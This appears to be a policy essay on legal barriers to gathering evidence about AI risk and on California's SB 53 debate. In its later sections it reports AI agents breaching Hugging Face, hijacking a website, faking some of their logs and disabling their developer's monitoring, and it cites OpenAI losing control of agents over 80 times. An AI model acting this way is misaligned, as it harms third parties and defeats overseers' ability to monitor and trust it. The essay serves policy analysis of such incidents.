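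The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than the lenient test, and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides presented more evidence.

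xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such a ruling would not bind federal courts in the other two states, but they could follow it. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, put the company's chance of winning at "probably pretty low". The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about products.

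A Ninth Circuit decision on climate reporting gives the best recent indication of which disclosures the First Amendment may allow states to require. On November 9, 2026, the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring them to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the risk assessments force companies to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a contested political subject. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still present their full case.

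If courts treat AI the same way, reporting a developer's test scores would be like reporting a company's own emissions, and so would reporting that the developer's agents ran code on another company's servers. A statement about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like a climate-risk assessment, so the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires may be vulnerable to legal challenge.

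California would have a good reply, because developers write their own safety frameworks under SB 53, whereas the climate law prescribed how companies should discuss risk. In another 2024 case, about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already have. The state's position is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because no customer is deciding whether to buy them. California might argue that investors need the information, an interest the court accepted for disclosures of companies' own emissions.

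Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect the disclosures to products. Not much evidence would be lost by following this advice. A law could require companies to report the scores, the number of trials, the testers' working time and the model version, and leave officials and outside scientists to judge the danger. The public would lose the developer's opinion of its model's risk, which is useful mainly because people can later hold the company to it.

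A duty to run tests should be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions, because it regulates what a company does. Companies may still challenge it. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a different AI law, arguing that restrictions on how developers design AI systems violate the First Amendment, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026).

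### Trade secrets

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI also made this argument against AB 2013, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Judge Bernal's refusal to suspend the law also covered this claim.

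Two older cases show when the argument works. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that a pesticide maker had given the government to sell its products. The company had no claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed officials to disclose it, but it could have a claim over data the government had promised to keep secret. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

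A legislature is therefore safer if it announces the disclosure rules in advance and asks for test results instead of development methods. Competitors can learn very little about how to build a model from its score on a virology test. The conflict is harder to avoid when the evidence concerns research speed or training methods, as in the METR assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted.

Industry groups object to audits on the same grounds. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that a bipartisan federal bill's auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs’ trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But sharing a secret with an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement does not make it public, so the objection mainly supports strict security and penalties for leaks.

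SB 53 deals with the problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also lets the developer decide what to remove. A legislature could let an official or a judge compare the published and full versions when someone challenges a redaction.

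Federal agencies also have wide power to withhold what companies tell them. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that business information can be exempt from public records requests without proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Test results that a developer shares with CAISI could easily meet that standard.

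### Incident reports as evidence in court

Suppose the father whose child received ten times the correct dose sues Model A's developer. If the developer had already reported 30 similar errors, those reports would help him prove that it knew about the danger. To avoid this, the developer's lawyers may advise staff to report as little as the law allows.

A company's fear that its reports will be used against it does not make a reporting duty unconstitutional, because the right against self-incrimination protects people, not corporations. But that fear can make the reports much less informative. OpenAI officials told California's attorney general how many times the company had lost control of its agents, and that number later appeared in the state's lawsuit against the company. Other developers may decide it is safer to disclose less.

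Keeping reports confidential is the mildest remedy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* explains that SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but this exemption does not stop someone who sues a developer from seeking the report and using it in court.

Federal law gives stronger protection in some other industries:

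- Nobody can use a railroad's mandatory accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident.
- Private parties cannot use a hospital's report about a faulty medical device in a civil case, unless the hospital knew that the report was false.
- Accident victims cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, but can use the facts that its investigators collected.

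These rules can encourage frank reports, but they keep evidence from the people who were harmed. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there. The county had asked for federal money to improve the intersection, and a federal law protected information collected for that purpose. The Supreme Court upheld the law but read it narrowly, so it did not protect records that other agencies, such as the police, had collected for their own reasons.

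With a similar limit, the law would protect only the developer's report, and the father could still demand the conversation, the model version and the internal messages about dosage errors. If the law protected everything connected with the report, the developer could keep its worst evidence from him by attaching it. Even the narrow rule could leave him unaware of the 30 other families, and so unsure what to ask for. Publishing the number and type of reports for each model would help him without revealing what the developer wrote.

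### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A law requiring each developer to report to a regulator does not conflict with this rule. Antitrust law becomes a problem when developers want to warn one another, for instance about a jailbreak that works on several chatbots, or to agree to delay releasing their models until someone has tested them.

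An agreement among AI developers to delay releases could look like an agreement to limit supply, which courts may treat as illegal whatever its purpose. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of breaking antitrust law is a central reason developers do not work together more on safety. If several companies wanted to give the government 90 days with each new model before release instead of 30, none could easily do so alone, and their lawyers might not let them make a joint agreement.

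The article's main example is distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Chris Meserole, head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had led its members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

This shows that companies act on the fear, but not that a court would rule against them. The article names no case in which anyone was punished for sharing safety findings, and it says some sharing is presumably legal already. Competition and personal rivalry also discourage cooperation, and companies can use antitrust law as a convenient excuse for not cooperating. The article's writers helped develop the bill it recommends.

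The same dispute arose over cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Their statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Companies now have less guidance on cooperating with competitors in general than they did then, because the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024.

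Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23 to create a similar exemption for AI. It would work as follows:

1. Companies could exchange information or help about listed risks, including weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, theft of models and loss of control.
2. They could also agree to delay or limit a model, if they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.
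3. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose.
4. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The burden of proof should discourage companies from using safety claims to disguise a cartel. It may also worry cautious lawyers, because a delay that reduces risk can also protect a company's sales. The list omits everyday harms such as dangerous medical advice or bias, so the legality of sharing reports about them would remain as uncertain as it is now.

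The bill would do little to inform the public. The government would have to keep the notices of planned delays secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek a court order. Several companies could therefore agree that a model was too dangerous to release, and the public might never learn why. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues, in a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This argument would be more convincing if the bill also required companies to publish a summary.

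### Privacy

Investigators often need the conversation in which something went wrong, but it may contain a user's medical history, a child's name or a confession. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data, especially health information. In the US, the Stored Communications Act limits when some services may reveal the contents of customers' messages. It is unclear how far that law covers chatbots, because the company's own product is the other party to the conversation.

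Privacy law seldom rules out a reporting duty altogether. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data when the law requires it to, so a clear reporting law can provide much of the permission needed. The duty still has to be limited to what investigators need.

A US copyright case has tested whether privacy concerns prevent a company from having to share its users' conversations. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade the privacy of users uninvolved in the dispute, but another judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court found it sufficient to remove those details and restrict who could read the files, and a regulator could apply the same conditions.

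Removing names does not always hide who someone is, since the father's conversation might also mention his town, his child's illness and the date of the hospital visit. To study common harms, a developer could let vetted researchers search conversations on the developer's computers and take away only totals. For a single serious incident, the simplest solution is to ask the user, who may be glad to share the conversation.

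### Classified test results

The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls if disclosure could damage national security. Officials have a strong reason to classify the details of a test that shows how to attack a power grid. Classification also keeps the test's score and method from outside scientists, as with the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The rules forbid officials to classify information merely to conceal mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but someone who cannot see a document can rarely prove that officials broke this rule, and judges usually defer to the officials.

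A developer can generally still publish its own test results, since the government does not control them. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even when a private person produced it. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. A company that finds its model can help design a nuclear weapon might therefore be unable to publish the evidence.

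Even when details of its tests are classified, CAISI could still disclose which models it has tested, the general kinds of danger it looked for and whether the developer fixed what it found.

### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The president cannot do so alone but can pressure states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have such laws. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state rules. California's SB 53 remains in force.

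In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also override state AI laws. In return, developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models. These terms come from a Reuters report, based mostly on unnamed sources, that Stan (2026) summarizes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not published the bill's text. They disagreed about how far the safety rules should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

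By early December the leading proposals had moved away from overriding stronger state laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would do so, and none has passed.

| What Congress does | Effect on testing and audits | Effect on incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developers keep the promises in their own frameworks; Illinois audits start in 2028 | California's duty continues; New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027 |
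| Overrides state laws for three years | Illinois could lose its first audits | State reports could stop until the period ends |
| Overrides state laws and adds federal safety duties | Federal testing could be stricter than any state's, but state audits could end | State reports could end unless the federal law replaces them |
| Sets a national minimum | Federal tests are added to state duties | Stronger state duties continue, with some duplication |

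Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules raise costs and discourage competition, as xAI did in its Colorado lawsuit. A single national system would also make incidents easier to compare, and federal officials have expertise that Cal OES may lack. But the argument about differing rules is fairly weak for incident reports from frontier developers, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Their deadlines differ, but a company can meet all of them by following the shortest.

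The greatest risk to evidence is a gap between the end of state reporting duties and the start of federal ones. If Congress cancelled the state duties at once and a federal agency took 18 months to write its rules, developers would not have to report incidents to anyone in the US during that time. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts. SB 53 already has a way to avoid duplication without preemption, since Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict or substantially similar.

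## Does a policy of gathering evidence speed up regulation or delay it?

When legislators lack evidence about a risk, they can wait for it or order companies to produce it. Researchers and politicians have argued over this choice since California debated SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI safety. Supporters of testing, incident reporting and safe harbors expect these measures to lead to better laws, while some advocates of stricter rules fear the measures will replace those laws.

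In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published on September 24, 2024, 17 researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". They defined neither phrase, so readers cannot tell how much evidence would be enough, or whether a duty to hire an auditor counts as highly committal.

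The researchers wanted governments to act in the meantime. They recommended more research on risks, greater transparency, and an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with adverse-event reports. But they did not specify what regulators should do to bring these about.

### The argument that waiting favors inaction

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testers can easily spot a model that insults a group of people, but may miss one that describes the group in subtly worse terms.

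A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also show that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to act on tobacco only with "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. They print both beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, with identifying details removed, and ask readers to guess which is which.

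The exercise shows how easily a call for evidence can serve as an excuse, but it does not show that the critics of SB 1047 were insincere, because people with good reasons to want more evidence would use similar words. Casper and colleagues also chose cases where the danger turned out to be real, and a fairer test would include feared harms that never occurred.

Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 essay, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of other AI companies, had industry ties that the essay did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 said that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

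Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge.

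"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policies that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments could require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, pay for independent assessments, report incidents and document how they would shut a model down. They could also require developers to disclose any safe harbor they offer to researchers. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies, while the US and the UK had each adopted one, the creation of a government AI institute.

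They argue that voluntary disclosure would not be enough, because companies have a reason to avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help someone who sues them. If every developer has to document risks, a company can no longer gain an advantage by keeping no records.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. Some companies find the duties too burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That reply is convincing for registering a model, which takes little more than paperwork, but less so for independent assessments, because skilled testers are in short supply. Others fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which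 is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

### What the two sides still disagree about

The *Science* article of July 2025, which Bommasani also led, came much closer to this position. It made producing evidence an aim of policy and supported outside testing, more disclosure and a safe harbor for researchers. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions, so the two groups were already talking.

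However, the *Science* scholars want governments to give developers incentives to test their models and bring in outsiders, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require them to do both.

Another disagreement is over marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to existing technology. The *Science* scholars want policy to concentrate on it. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative, and that opponents of regulation can use this uncertainty. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 for keeping existing rules until the marginal risks are understood.

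### If-then rules and their weak points

An if-then rule is meant to avoid the disagreement by setting a response before anyone knows whether it will be needed. The 2024 essay proposed a "blueprint" of this kind, which would match particular abilities or harms to policy responses.

Suppose a state adopts the following rule. If a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network without human help in at least 20 percent of attempts, its developer must keep it off the internet until an outside team has checked the containment.

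The developer then runs 50 attempts, and eight succeed, or 16 percent, so the rule does not apply. But with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 29 percent, and the true rate could easily be above the threshold. The state could instead apply the rule unless the developer can rule out a rate of 20 percent. The same result would then trigger the rule, and the developer would need about 400 attempts at the same success rate to show that the model was below the threshold. The developer would therefore have a reason to run more tests, whereas under the first wording it can benefit from running few.

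A company can write the condition that triggers a safeguard, interpret it and decide whether its own model meets it. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to *Fortune* (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability.

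A company can also set its own trigger and act on it. In August, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place, according to *Fortune* (2026). The pause is good evidence that a company's own rule can change what it does. But it came just after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules at the time, and a developer that sets its own thresholds can raise or lower them.

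A rule that depends on a test result has no effect if nobody runs the test. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a reporting duty begins with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it. The state in the example could require a test every three months and treat a missing or inadequate test as if the model had reached the threshold.

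People also have to respond to what they find. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A rule requiring staff to stop the test after any unauthorized internet access might have prevented the attack, if they had followed it.

### California changes course

California has tried both approaches. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and have a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress objected that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

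Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, five days after the essay's date, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The essay mentioned the debate over SB 1047 but took no position on the bill. Newsom turned to academics for advice, and five of the essay's signatories, including Fei-Fei Li and Bommasani, worked on the resulting California report.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, adopted the report's emphasis on transparency but left out the vetoed bill's requirements for audits and a kill switch. It was meant to produce evidence that could inform later laws.

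The Hugging Face attack provided evidence in the summer of 2026. *Fortune* (2026) reported afterward that policymakers had often dismissed warnings about AI escaping control as alarmist, and that some security experts had thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident, would make them act.

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress when he commented, believes the bill would have covered the attack. Its text gives him some support, because it counted a model's autonomous behavior as a reportable incident if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

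In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. On September 18 he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend further changes to the law that would require outside evaluations, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and a kill switch, and would widen incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that some of these measures had been in the bill he vetoed.

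The agencies' recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that:

- the state, not the companies, should set minimum safety standards
- companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- companies should report more kinds of incidents
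- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input

Alondra Nelson, who had signed the 2024 essay, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. She may not support every proposal, but her role suggests that someone can ask for strong evidence and still help design binding rules once more evidence exists.

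The demand for evidence delayed audits and a kill switch in California, but the state moved quickly once the evidence became public. It returned to these measures almost 26 months after the veto, when Newsom ordered the new proposals. He gave that order 59 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

### Where the evidence came from

Very little of the public evidence behind this change came through SB 53's reporting channels.

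| Evidence | How the public learned of it | Did SB 53 require the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | No |
| OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI announced it five days later | No, according to Cal OES |
| The agents had faked some of their logs | Outside evaluators, invited by OpenAI, reported it | No |
| Agents had hijacked a German website | Reuters linked OpenAI to the incident | No |
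| OpenAI's system cards lacked the promised risk tiers | The Midas Project compared published documents | Yes, it required the framework and summaries of assessments |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | California's attorney general included it in a lawsuit | No |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. It wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", KQED reported. If the victim had been a small company that couldn't investigate, or one that preferred to keep quiet, the public might have learned of the attack much later. Even the attorney general's figure depended on this disclosure, because his investigation began after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

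Other pressures influenced Newsom. Kuang reports that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that several industry leaders had supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. The executive order also cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. The attack was probably the most important cause, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the others.

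SB 53 may have contributed in ways outsiders cannot see. Large developers' confidential summaries of the risks of internal use are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and officials could have learned something important from them. Neither the order nor the announcement of the recommendations mentions the summaries.

The law also helped because its failure was public. Cal OES testified that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, which gave legislators a specific definition to fix. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

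Once a law exists, companies can also try to reshape it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, and that its request defined the serious incidents developers should watch for as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would apparently exclude incidents in which agents disabled only OpenAI's own monitoring.

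### Transparency first or binding standards now?

On November 10, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the fullest defense of California's approach, *Trust but Verify*. Singer and colleagues argue that companies should design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for government bodies to check, because AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule could lock in a bad policy. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to go further by strengthening outside evaluation, getting enough information about serious incidents and preparing for recursive self-improvement.

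SB 53 gave the state little power to verify anything, so the incidents of 2026 only partly test the combination of trust and verification that Singer and colleagues defend. The law's record is better evidence against trust without verification.

Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organizations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic. One adviser is at OpenAI, and another contributor is at Cal OES. Unlike the 2024 essay, the Carnegie report lists these moves.

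In a September 16 letter to US Senate leaders, a coalition of 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, argued that transparency was not enough. They asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. Their main objection was that companies still set their own rules and, when disclosure is voluntary, reveal only what they choose.

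The coalition is right that disclosure cannot stop a company from taking a risk it has openly described. But officials also need evidence to set a binding standard, because they have to decide which tests to require and what result is acceptable. Mandatory audits would supply some of that evidence. California's November recommendations combine the two positions. The state would set standards, informed by more testing and reporting.

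None of those recommendations is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new AI laws before they passed, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Four legislators have drafted bills based on the recommendations. The bills could take effect immediately if the Legislature passed them in a special session, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call one. He has promised to work for "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Unless the bills specify who can declare an emergency and on what evidence, the power to shut down a model will have the same weaknesses as other if-then rules.
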